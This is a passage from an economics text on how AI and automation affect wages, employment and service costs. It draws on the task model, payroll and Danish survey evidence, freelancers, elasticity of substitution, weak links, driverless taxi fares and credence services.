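In the town example, the number of workers replaced and the growth in spending were separate assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, connect them. They treat production as a range of tasks, each of which either people or capital performs, and start from the identity

wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added

where value added is an industry's revenue minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share equals the share of tasks that people perform.

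Suppose people perform 80 of an industry's 100 tasks and value added is $1,000, so the wage bill is $800. Software then takes over ten of their tasks, and labour's share falls to 70 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The software also lowers costs, so the industry produces more and needs more labour for the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect. If value added grows by 2 per cent, the wage bill falls to $714. It returns to $800 only if value added grows by about 14 per cent.

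The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker displaces as many people as a much cheaper one but adds little to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that these "so-so technologies" are a greater threat to pay than machines that save more, and give automated customer service as an example.

The saving also depends on wages. A program that does an hour's work for $25 saves $35 if the worker earned $60, but only $5 if the worker earned $30. Automation is therefore more likely to raise pay where labour is scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why robots seem to have been better for workers in Germany and Japan, where the workforce is ageing, than for those in the United States. If displaced workers push wages down, further automation saves less and does less to raise demand for labour, although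 firms also have less reason to automate.

The model's third force is the creation of new tasks for people, which raises labour's share again. From about 1850 to 1870, American farmers adopted horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, and labour's share of value added in farming fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Total demand for labour still rose, as economic activity moved to industry, which paid out a larger share of its value added in wages. Labour's share in industry also rose, from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890, as factories created new jobs.

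Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the size of each force in the United States since 1947.

| Contribution to growth in the wage bill per person, per year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth in the wage bill per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

New tasks made up almost exactly for displacement by automation until 1987, but then fell short, and by 2017 the shortfall had reduced demand for labour by about 10 per cent. Productivity elsewhere in the economy was still raising the pay that employers could offer teachers, but by less than before. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the displacement figures from falls in an industry's labour share that changes in wages and capital costs could not explain, so an industry whose firms raised their profit margins would also appear to have automated.

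### Expert tasks and routine tasks

The task model reveals little about which workers gain or lose. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay in an occupation depends on whether machines take over its expert tasks or its simpler ones. In their model, a worker must be able to do every task left in the job, so the hardest one determines who can enter. Automating the simple tasks raises the job's average difficulty, so fewer people can do it and pay rises. If machines take over the expert tasks instead, more people qualify and pay falls.

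Their main example compares two clerical jobs that American employers computerised over the same decades. Computers took over the basic bookkeeping of accounting clerks, leaving them the problems that need specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding work, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Average real hourly pay, 1980 | Average real hourly pay, 2018 |
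|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay and employment moved in opposite directions in both jobs. To find out whether this was typical, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. Relative pay rose and relative employment fell in occupations that lost simple tasks, and the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks.

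Automation can change which workers a service needs, and therefore which employers it competes with for them. A school that needs graduates has to compete with other employers of graduates. If a program supplied the subject knowledge and planned the lessons, and the teacher only had to encourage pupils and keep order, the school could hire people without degrees and would compete with shops and warehouses instead. Teachers' pay could then fall even while graduates' pay rose elsewhere. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson point out that the same change opens the work to people who could not do it before.

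In the model, a displaced expert can take a simpler job, but people in simpler jobs cannot take the expert's. Autor and Thompson cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which workers who lost routine work mainly pushed down the pay of less-educated workers. AI that replaces experts could therefore lower pay in services that do not use it.

Autor and Thompson assume that buyers respond strongly to lower prices, but acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because offices already had all the bookkeeping they needed. Average pay also rose partly because of which clerks remained, and those who lost their jobs did not get the raise. They also assume that every occupation keeps some tasks that no machine can do, which was hardly true of telephone operators.

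### What employees' records show

The clearest changes since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

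Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed. Less hiring still weakens service workers' outside options, because a young teacher cannot use a programmer's salary to bargain for a raise if nobody is hiring junior programmers. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI to support their own work, especially for experienced staff.

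Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample includes only firms that were present throughout the period, and it overrepresents large firms.

Data from Denmark raise further doubts about the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They compared the earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but they already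 did before ChatGPT appeared. The estimated effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was zero, and the data rule out an average effect above 2 per cent.

The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Someone who does eight hours' work in seven is 14 per cent more productive, so if employers had passed on even half of that gain as higher pay, it would probably have shown up in the data.

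The time savings seem to have gone into more work. Of the chatbot users, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than a tenth took more breaks or leisure. About 8 per cent of users took on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where the employer had no chatbot policy, tools or training, and about 17 per cent did where it had. Teachers, for example, now check homework for AI-written text. The new tasks did not raise pay either. By contrast, the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, and that such work pays more because few people have the expertise it needs. Checking a chatbot's output may be too similar to existing work to earn higher pay.

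The typical user's pay gain may have been too small to detect. The first version of the Danish study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3 per cent. If employers passed on half of that, pay would rise by 1.5 per cent, which the 2026 update cannot rule out.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in the young workers' share of jobs. This suggests that something else, such as the state of the economy, caused most of the Danish decline. However, firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it, and comparing adopters with other firms would miss this. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American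 ones, and the American gap widened during those months.

Chatbot users in Denmark changed occupation more often, especially into IT support and office work, where no licence is required. The earnings of those who switched grew by 12 percentage points more than those of other employed workers. This fits the idea that chatbots help people qualify for better offers. But most of the comparison group stayed in their jobs, and people often change jobs for a raise, so the 12 points overstate what chatbots contributed.

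### Freelancers, whose price is their pay

Freelancers' earnings should react to AI sooner than employees' pay, because a freelancer on a platform such as Upwork or Fiverr agrees a new price for every job, while an employee's pay usually changes once a year. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites a study of a leading platform in which job posts for easily automated writing and coding fell by 21 per cent, relative to more manual work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared.

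There were fewer posts, and the remaining jobs do not seem to have paid better. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, summarises research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost both work and earnings. Those with strong records were not protected, and some of the best may have lost more than others. This would fit Autor and Thompson's argument if the tools let less skilled rivals produce similar work. Marciniak also summarises a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent and the least experienced agents gained most. That study covered one firm, so it cannot show how wages responded across the market.

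Hasan's interviews suggest how faster work can lead to lower prices. Between May and August 2025, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in design, software, marketing and writing, 25 of them students. Twenty-one used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of those 16 thought it would affect other people, such as beginners, those who did not update their skills or those in other fields.

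One participant, who had moved from design to academic writing, said his circle had an informal rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now charge one to three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva, and concluded that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down". A woman who sells marketing services said that clients justify low offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." Even if the client is wrong or never tries it, a believable threat to do without the freelancer is enough to lower the price, much as a believable outside offer is enough to raise an employee's pay.

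Hasan calls this the adoption bind. Each freelancer has good reason to use AI, but once rivals and clients have the same tools, the price is based on the shorter working time. In the earlier example, the first tax preparers to adopt the program likewise lost their profit once others had it. Freelance platforms have few barriers to entry and far more workers than jobs, so they are about as close to that example as real markets get.

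Pay can rise even when the price per job falls. If a logo takes half an hour instead of two hours and its price falls from $5 to $2, the designer's hourly pay rises from $2.50 to $4, but only with enough orders to fill the time. If orders still come in at one every two hours, the designer earns $2 in that time instead of $5. Hasan's interviews include no earnings data to show which outcome is more common. Only three participants described pressure on prices directly, none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and Hasan presents the bind as an idea to test. Freelancers are also a poor guide to nurses or schoolteachers, whose clients cannot easily do the job themselves with a program.

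### How much a few years of data can show

None of these studies directly tests Baumol's link between productivity and wages. The Danish study measures the difference in pay between AI users and non-users. If AI made Danish offices more productive and competition for staff raised everyone's pay by 3 per cent, the measured effect would still be zero. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Baumol's theory also predicts a zero, because it says that people's pay follows the economy as a whole and not their own productivity. Nordhaus found this pattern across American industries.

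Humlum and Vestergaard recognise the problem and argue that any general effect must be small. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for a stable 20 per cent of hours and earnings in the Danish economy, and 99.5 per cent of non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings. They also calculate that chatbots could hardly have changed the pay of non-users without first changing the pay of users. These checks make a large shift in pay towards or away from exposed occupations unlikely. The checks are weaker evidence against a change in pay across all occupations, because the 20 per cent share would stay the same and a hairdresser would have no way of knowing that AI had caused a raise.

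A slowdown in pay growth is also hard to detect in its first few years. Suppose automation slowed the growth of outside offers from 2 to 1 per cent a year. After two years, a teacher would earn about 2 per cent less than otherwise, roughly the smallest effect detectable in the Danish data even without the missing intercept. After 35 years, the period in the earlier example of teachers whose pay lagged, the shortfall would be 29 per cent.

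A better test would be whether pay in services that AI has barely changed, such as child care and hairdressing, falls behind in places where office hiring has dropped most. In the American payroll data, employment of young people grew by 10 per cent in the less exposed occupations, which hints at the movement between jobs that would cause this. Some of them may have gone there because they could not find office jobs, but firms that survive for the whole period tend to grow anyway. Base pay did not adjust in the exposed occupations, but that does not settle the question either, because an equal fall in pay in the exposed and less exposed occupations would leave no gap between them.

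## What partial automation does to a service's cost

Wages affect a service's cost only through the work people still do. Most AI programs take over only some of that work, so they make the service cheaper, but its cost still depends on wages.

Suppose a service costs $100, all of it labour, and a program can do $60 worth of the work for $6. The remaining labour costs $40, so the service now costs $46, of which labour is 87 per cent. If competition keeps the price equal to unit cost, the price falls from $100 to $46. If wages then double and the program's price stays the same, labour costs $80 and the service $86, compared with $200 without the program.

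| What the program does | Cost at first | Labour's share of the cost | Cost after wages double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | 100% | $200 |
| $60 of the work | $46 | 87% | $86 |
| $60 of the work, but people spend $10 of labour checking it | $56 | 89% | $106 |
| $90 of the work | $19 | 53% | $29 |
| All of the work | $10 | 0% | $10 |

The saving in the second row is permanent. However much wages rise, the service costs less than half of what it would have without the program. But the cost soon grows almost as fast as wages. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year, the cost rises by about 1.7 per cent a year at first and by nearly 1.9 per cent once wages have doubled, and after about 43 years it is back at $100. The program would therefore look like a cure for the cost disease to someone who compared the price just before and just after it arrived, but seem to have done nothing if they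 looked only at the following decades.

Halving the program's price would save only $3 of the $46 cost, and even a free program would leave $40 of labour. If wages grow by 2 per cent a year, the provider has to keep cutting the remaining labour by about 2 per cent a year to hold the cost steady. Rising wages also strengthen the incentive to automate. Automating more of the work saves 90 cents at first for each dollar that work originally cost, but $1.90 after wages have doubled.

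### Computing in the 1970s

*Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985) calls this pattern asymptotic stagnancy. A partly automated activity comes to behave like a stagnant one because its remaining human part makes up most of its cost. In a passage quoted in the Asymptosis blog post *Asymptotically Stagnant Activities*, the paper describes the progressive part as "innovating itself out of its cost-dominating position". The faster the machines improve, the sooner this happens.

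Computing was a surprising example, since no industry was improving its machines faster. Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* cites estimates that handicraft work, mainly writing software, rose from perhaps 20 per cent of computing budgets to some 80 per cent during the 1970s, as hardware became cheap. Baumol concluded that computing was coming to resemble violin playing and tutoring, and that its price would eventually rise relative to manufactured goods.

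The gains from cheaper hardware can slow sharply even if its price keeps falling at the same rate. Suppose a fixed amount of computing costs $100 at the start of a decade, $80 for hardware and $20 for people, and the cost of people stays the same. If hardware prices fall by about 24 per cent a year, after ten years the hardware costs $5, the total is $25, and people account for 80 per cent of it. After another ten years at the same rate, the hardware costs 31 cents and the total is $20.31. The total falls by 75 per cent in the first decade and 19 per cent in the second. Actual budgets also grew as companies bought more computing, so the 80 per cent figure shows how the money was divided but not how far the cost of a given job fell.

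Baumol also suspected that the rising cost of computing could slow the rest of the economy. Computers make factories more productive, which raises wages everywhere, including programmers' wages, so computing becomes more expensive relative to its alternatives. For example, a factory can schedule production by computer and need fewer machines, but if computing is too expensive, it schedules by hand and buys more machines. Slower adoption of computers then slows productivity growth, which eases the pressure on wages until computing spreads again. Baumol pointed out that American productivity growth swung up and down very often between 1884 and 1969, which is consistent with such a cycle, but many other things could cause these swings.

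Later figures support only part of the argument. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that multifactor productivity in American computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 12.8 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, while in the publishing industries, which include software, it grew by 1.8 per cent. The human part of computing therefore lagged far behind the hardware, as Baumol expected. But a service suffers from the cost disease only if its productivity grows more slowly than that of the economy as a whole, and publishing outpaced the average for private businesses, which was 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the publishing figure also covers newspapers and books.

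### Programs that write programs

AI now writes much of the software that Baumol treated as handicraft. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that runs opposite to Baumol's. AI companies use AI to write code and develop the next models, which makes AI cheaper, so they use more of it. Statisticians could price computers and their software separately in the personal computer era, but the price of an AI service reflects improvements in chips, code and data all at once, so Bontadini and colleagues propose a single price for what the whole system delivers. Splitting a budget into cheap hardware and expensive software therefore no longer separates the progressive part from the stagnant one.

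Human work remains, however, and its share of the cost can recover after an initial fall. In Baumol's proportions for the end of the 1970s, a computing budget of $100 consists of $20 for hardware and $80 for people. If AI does half of the people's work at a tenth of the cost, the total falls to $64 and the people's share falls from 80 to 63 per cent. If the hardware and the AI then become ten times cheaper, the total falls to $42.40 and the people's share rises to 94 per cent. The remaining human work is deciding what the software should do, checking it and fitting it into the business.

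Much of that work falls to the companies that use software rather than those that write it. Bontadini and colleagues argue that a firm has to redesign its procedures and train its staff before AI makes it much more productive. They treat coordination, which includes deciding who does what and adjusting the plan, as a separate task. Coordination is hard to automate because it depends on judgment and context, although they expect AI to take over parts of it, such as tracking supplies. Their estimates suggest that firms have so far invested too little in this reorganisation. A law firm could therefore pay very little for a drafting program but a great deal for the time its partners spend changing how the firm works.

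In the same team's data, software producers make up only about 6 per cent of the American economy outside farming but contributed more than 40 per cent of the acceleration in multifactor productivity growth after 2017. Making software was therefore one of the economy's progressive activities in this period, not a drag on growth. Baumol's mechanism still applies to any human work that remains, but his 1970s example is a poor guide to which work that will be. He expected programming to resist automation, but it was one of the first professional skills that AI could largely take over.

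### Elasticity of substitution

The $46 example assumes that the service always needs the same $40 worth of human work, however cheap the program becomes. But a provider can often use the program more and human workers less. For example, a clinic might let a program answer more of its patients' questions and book fewer follow-up calls with nurses.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of program to labour that a provider uses when their relative price changes by one per cent. If the program becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour, the provider uses about 5 per cent more of it per hour of labour when σ is 0.5, and about 20 per cent more when σ is 2. When σ is 0, the proportions don't change. When σ is 1, the change in quantities offsets the change in price, so each input keeps the same share of the cost.

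The next table applies this to the same service. At the start, labour makes up 40 per cent of the cost, and the work that the program can do makes up the other 60 per cent. The program then does that work at a tenth of the old cost, and afterwards wages double.

| σ | Cost after automation | Labour's share of the cost | Cost after wages double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $46 | 87% | $86 |
| 0.5 | $35 | 68% | $57 |
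| 1 | $25 | 40% | $33 |
| 2 | $16 | 6% | $16 |

If the elasticity of substitution between the program and labour is below 1, labour's share of the service's cost grows as the program gets cheaper, and the service becomes asymptotically stagnant. If it is above 1, labour's share shrinks, and wages soon have little effect on the cost. The threshold is the same whether the program is ten or a thousand times cheaper than labour.

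The same measure, σ, applies to households choosing between services and goods, and it determines how much stagnant services slow economic growth. Baumol's two cases, a fixed ratio of lessons to goods and a fixed division of spending, correspond to σ = 0 and σ = 1. After 70 years in the economy of teachers and factory workers, the price of goods relative to lessons has fallen to about a quarter of its starting level. If σ is 0, people spend 80 per cent of their money on lessons, and growth has fallen to 0.4 per cent a year. If σ is 0.5, they spend about 67 per cent on lessons, and growth has fallen to about 0.67 per cent. If σ is 1, spending stays evenly split and growth stays at 1 per cent. If σ is 2, lessons take only 20 per cent of spending and growth has risen to 1.6 per cent, the opposite of the slowdown Baumol predicted.

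In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American multifactor productivity growth over the next decade. Across 65 industries, they project the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. Such uneven gains can cause a Baumol effect that limits overall growth, but the researchers find that this effect stays small if buyers substitute readily enough between industries or if workers and capital can move freely.

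If the projection is right, some industries may switch roles. Law and accounting may become progressive, while building work and personal care, which AI changes less, become relatively more expensive. The estimate may be too low, because Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI raises productivity by 30 per cent in the tasks it affects, a figure based mostly on experiments run between 2020 and 2023 with much weaker models than today's.

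Filippucci and colleagues show in a supplement that the slowdown would be worse if workers couldn't move into stagnant services, so the condition about workers moving only seems to contradict Baumol, who blamed the slowdown on that move. Suppose that in the economy of teachers and factory workers, with σ = 0.5, factory workers now produce four times as many goods as before. If people can change jobs, some move into teaching, goods cost a quarter of their old price relative to lessons, and a third of spending goes on goods. If nobody can change jobs, shops have to sell four times as many goods to people who would rather have more lessons, so the relative price of goods falls to a sixteenth and only a fifth of spending goes on them. Further progress in the factories is worth less in the second case because people spend less on goods. Licensing rules that keep displaced office workers out of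 teaching or nursing would therefore increase both the drag and the price of those services.

### Weak links

A similar limit applies to production, which consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Economists call the slowest of these tasks weak links. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

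Jones and Tonetti add up the tasks with the formula

Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, it becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. Making the first task ten times more productive raises the total to 1.82, and making it infinitely productive raises it to 2, the output of the second task.

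From the formula they calculate the most that the economy could gain if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's income, and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a remote employee could do on a computer accounts for about a third.

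| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive desk work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

They use 0.3, the average in a review of studies of substitution between capital and labour. Two recent studies put it at 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because they include the effect of automating new tasks. Computers' share of the private economy's income also suggests that σ is below 1. It fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although companies use vastly more computing power than they did then. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share would have risen.

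The 19 per cent is low partly because the formula leaves displaced workers idle. Desk work earns about half of all labour income, so if all workers earn the same, automating it frees half the workforce. If the freed workers all moved into the remaining human tasks and doubled the output of those tasks, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent. That is optimistic, because an accountant cannot immediately do a nurse's job as well as a nurse. How much weak links limit the gain therefore depends on how easily people can move to them, as well as on what machines can do.

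Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed. Similarly, in the $100 service, making the program cheaper saves at most another $6, while moving more of the human work to the program can save up to $36.

The 87 per cent estimate depends on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list each industry's tasks and judge which had been automated in each decade. ChatGPT estimated that businesses automated about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still did each year. If the true rate was half that, Jones and Tonetti's method can no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, and it no longer produces the 87 per cent estimate. With ChatGPT's rate and σ = 0.1, the estimate is 57 per cent. The claim that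 weak links explain most past growth therefore depends on these figures, though the logic of weak links does not.

Jones and Tonetti build on a 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and make growth accelerate without limit, but sectors that are hard to improve hold growth back. According to Jones and Tonetti, that model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and goods production, and their own model behaves the same way. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

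If machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks, infinite productivity at the other 95 per cent multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ = 0.3. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 per cent. Jones and Tonetti suggest that helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night may be one of the tasks machines can never do. If so, the cost of a nursing home would follow carers' wages, however good its software became.

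Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario Jones considers, because its author expects automation to come sooner. The evidence for a low σ comes from decades in which machines took over tasks slowly. It is good evidence that people and machines complement each other while people still do much of the work, but weak on how long that will last.

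Coey (2025) makes the more basic objection that σ can change. When one sector improves much faster than another, firms have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for whatever has become expensive, and a model with a fixed σ leaves this out. In Coey's example, an economy that produces only houses and code still needs builders because code cannot replace housing, but fewer services than we might expect are as hard to replace as houses. Coey adds that measured economic growth can be slow while living standards improve enormously, because statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, and a product that becomes almost free has almost no weight.

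### Services that other firms buy

A stagnant service slows growth less when other industries use it as an input. Oulton showed, using the example of car makers that buy audits, that even small productivity gains at the audit firms add to the car makers' own. If a car maker spends a tenth of its budget on services like the one in the first table, and their price falls from $100 to $46, its costs fall by 5.4 per cent. People who buy cars then gain even if they never hire an auditor.

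Whether labour moves into such services again depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the services a company buys and the labour it employs directly. If business services become more productive, their price falls relative to wages. Oulton finds that the car maker then buys so much more of them that their share of the workforce rises if σ is above 1, while their share falls if σ is below 1.

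In 1950, finance and business services accounted for about 3 to 4 per cent of all hours worked in Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Japan. By 1996 their share was around 13 per cent in the first three countries and about 9 per cent in Germany and Japan. In Oulton's account, this expansion may have raised the growth rate, although it resembles Baumol's disease because productivity in these services grew more slowly than in manufacturing in most of the five countries.

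Part of the increase may be relabelling, since a manufacturer that hires an outside firm to do its payroll moves the same work from manufacturing to services in the statistics. Oulton's argument also requires some productivity growth in the services. Output per hour in American finance and business services fell by 0.08 per cent a year between 1973 and 1996, though mismeasured output could explain the fall.

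AI could quickly make these services more productive but reduce their workforce. A company that has to buy one audit a year has a σ close to zero for audits, so faster audits leave auditors with less work. The company still benefits from the lower cost, and its customers may too, but the gain happens only once. A company that responds to cheaper legal advice by consulting lawyers about every contract has a higher σ, and its lawyers may keep their jobs.

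### When the buyer wants a person

Full automation cuts the cost to $10 in the first table, but only if buyers accept a service without a person in it. For some buyers the labour is the product, as Baumol argued about teaching and live music, so improving the program doesn't lower the price of what they want.

Suppose the human version of a service costs $100 and the automated one $10. If wages double, the human version costs $200 while the automated one still costs $10, so the human version's relative price doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, people buy 29 per cent fewer human versions for each automated one but spend 41 per cent more on them relative to automated ones, so the human provider's share of spending rises. If the elasticity is 2, they buy 75 per cent fewer and spend half as much, so that share falls.

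People have faced this choice longest in music. A recording needs musicians, but it spreads the cost of their work over everyone who buys it. Suppose an album takes $200,000 worth of work by musicians, engineers and publicists. That comes to $20 each for 10,000 buyers, or 20 cents each for a million. If wages double, each of the million buyers pays 40 cents. A concert for 1,000 people that takes $50,000 worth of work comes to $50 a seat, or $100 after wages double, and the size of the hall limits how many people can share the cost.

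Copying a film or a song costs almost nothing, but making a new one can still be expensive. Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the “New Economy”*, gave examples from the early 2000s, when a video to promote a single song could cost more than a million dollars and a film tens of millions. As equipment gets cheaper, human work comes to make up most of such budgets. The budget of each new work therefore rises with wages, but the cost per viewer or listener can keep falling if the audience grows.

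A private tutor is like a live concert, and recorded lectures and tutoring programs are like albums. A school that replaces some tutoring with recordings or programs spends less per pupil, and the saving is worthwhile as long as the pupils learn as much.

Coey mentions recordings as evidence that even Baumol's favourite example of a stagnant service has acquired good substitutes, but notes that technology by definition cannot satisfy a demand for authentic human work. It is uncertain how common that demand is. Some people who say they want a human doctor or teacher may mean that they expect better care or teaching, and could change their minds if a program provided it. Others may want a person even if the program is just as good. As programs improve, σ will rise for the first group but not for the second. Surveys that ask whether people prefer a human cannot easily separate the two groups,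 but prices can give some evidence where both versions are on sale.

### Taxis without drivers

Taxis are such a market. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides in driverless cars and competes with Uber and Lyft, which mostly use human drivers. People take taxis to get somewhere, so most passengers should not mind losing the driver. If driverless taxis matched the last row of the first table, they would be far cheaper.

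So far Waymo's driverless rides have been more expensive than rides with Uber or Lyft. The price-comparison app Obi found in June 2025 that an average Waymo ride cost almost $5 more than an Uber ride and almost $6 more than a Lyft ride, according to SlashGear's *Here's How Much A Waymo Ride Will Cost You*. Obi's figures for late 2025, reported in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, put the average fare in the San Francisco Bay Area at $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. The gap had narrowed to $2.22 (13 per cent) with Uber and $4.22 (27 per cent) with Lyft. Many Americans also tip human drivers, and if these averages leave out tips, a 13 per cent tip would close the gap with Uber.

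One reason for the high fares is that Waymo has replaced the driver with an expensive machine. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an investor research report, puts the cost of each converted Jaguar at about $150,000. The cars carry passengers about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for Uber, and drive many miles empty. Demand at the busiest time of day is four times that at the quietest, and Waymo's cars lose value even when no one is riding in them, whereas Uber's drivers can go home when business is slow.

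Suppose a $150,000 car is available for 16 hours a day, lasts five years and carries passengers 35 per cent of the time it is available. The vehicle then costs about $15 for each hour with a passenger, which would offset much of the savings from not paying a driver. Waymo is moving to purpose-built cars that cost less than $50,000. If it also matched Uber's 55 per cent use, the vehicle would cost about $3 for each hour with a passenger.

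Fares also depend on what passengers will pay. Waymo has kept its fleets small and uses them mostly for the busiest periods, so it has little reason to undercut human drivers. The tax preparers who had the program also had little reason to undercut their rivals, since they could not serve the whole town, but they could not charge more either because customers saw no difference between the returns. Waymo does charge more than human drivers, so many of its passengers must prefer something about the ride, such as the privacy, the newer car or the way it drives.

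The average covers only people who chose to ride without a driver, but it shows that a preference for human service can be absent or even reversed. A passenger who pays extra to ride without a driver is unlikely to pay a higher price for a human one, whereas a parent choosing a nursery may strongly prefer human care.

Over time, the more important difference is how each kind of fare responds to wages. If Waymo's fare stayed at $19.69 while Uber's and Lyft's rose by 2 per cent a year with drivers' pay, Uber's would match it after six years and Lyft's after about twelve. Waymo's cost still depends partly on wages, because people clean, charge and repair the cars. If vehicles become as cheap as the company hopes, this work could become the largest part of the cost, and driverless fares would start to rise with those workers' pay.

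## Services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

When buyers cannot judge the quality of a service even after receiving it, a seller who saves labour can also lower the quality without their noticing. A patient who recovers after a course of antibiotics doesn't know whether the drug worked or the illness passed by itself. A company whose auditor reports no errors doesn't know whether there were none or the auditor missed them. A taxi passenger, by contrast, knows at the end of the ride whether the car went to the right place.

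Whether buyers can judge a service's quality is a separate question from whether statisticians can measure it. A client can see that a haircut is better than the last one even if no price index records the improvement. Researchers could put a value on the longer lives of heart attack patients as a group, but no survivor can know whether the treatment saved them. Measurement errors distort the published figures, but when buyers cannot judge quality, sellers may be able to provide poor service without losing customers.

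### Three ways to cheat a client

A credence service is one whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. For example, a patient feels the same after losing a healthy appendix as after losing a diseased one. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described such qualities in 1973 and called them credence qualities because the buyer has to take them on trust. Buyers can check other qualities before they pay, such as the colour of a shirt, or soon afterwards, such as the taste of a meal. Medicine, law, audit, car repair, financial advice and much of teaching are credence services.

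The seller of such a service usually decides how much of it the buyer needs. In 2006, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer modeled the resulting kinds of fraud together. Overtreatment means selling more than the client needs, such as a brain scan for an ordinary headache. Undertreatment means providing too little to solve the problem. Overcharging means billing for more than the seller delivered, such as ten hours for six hours' work.

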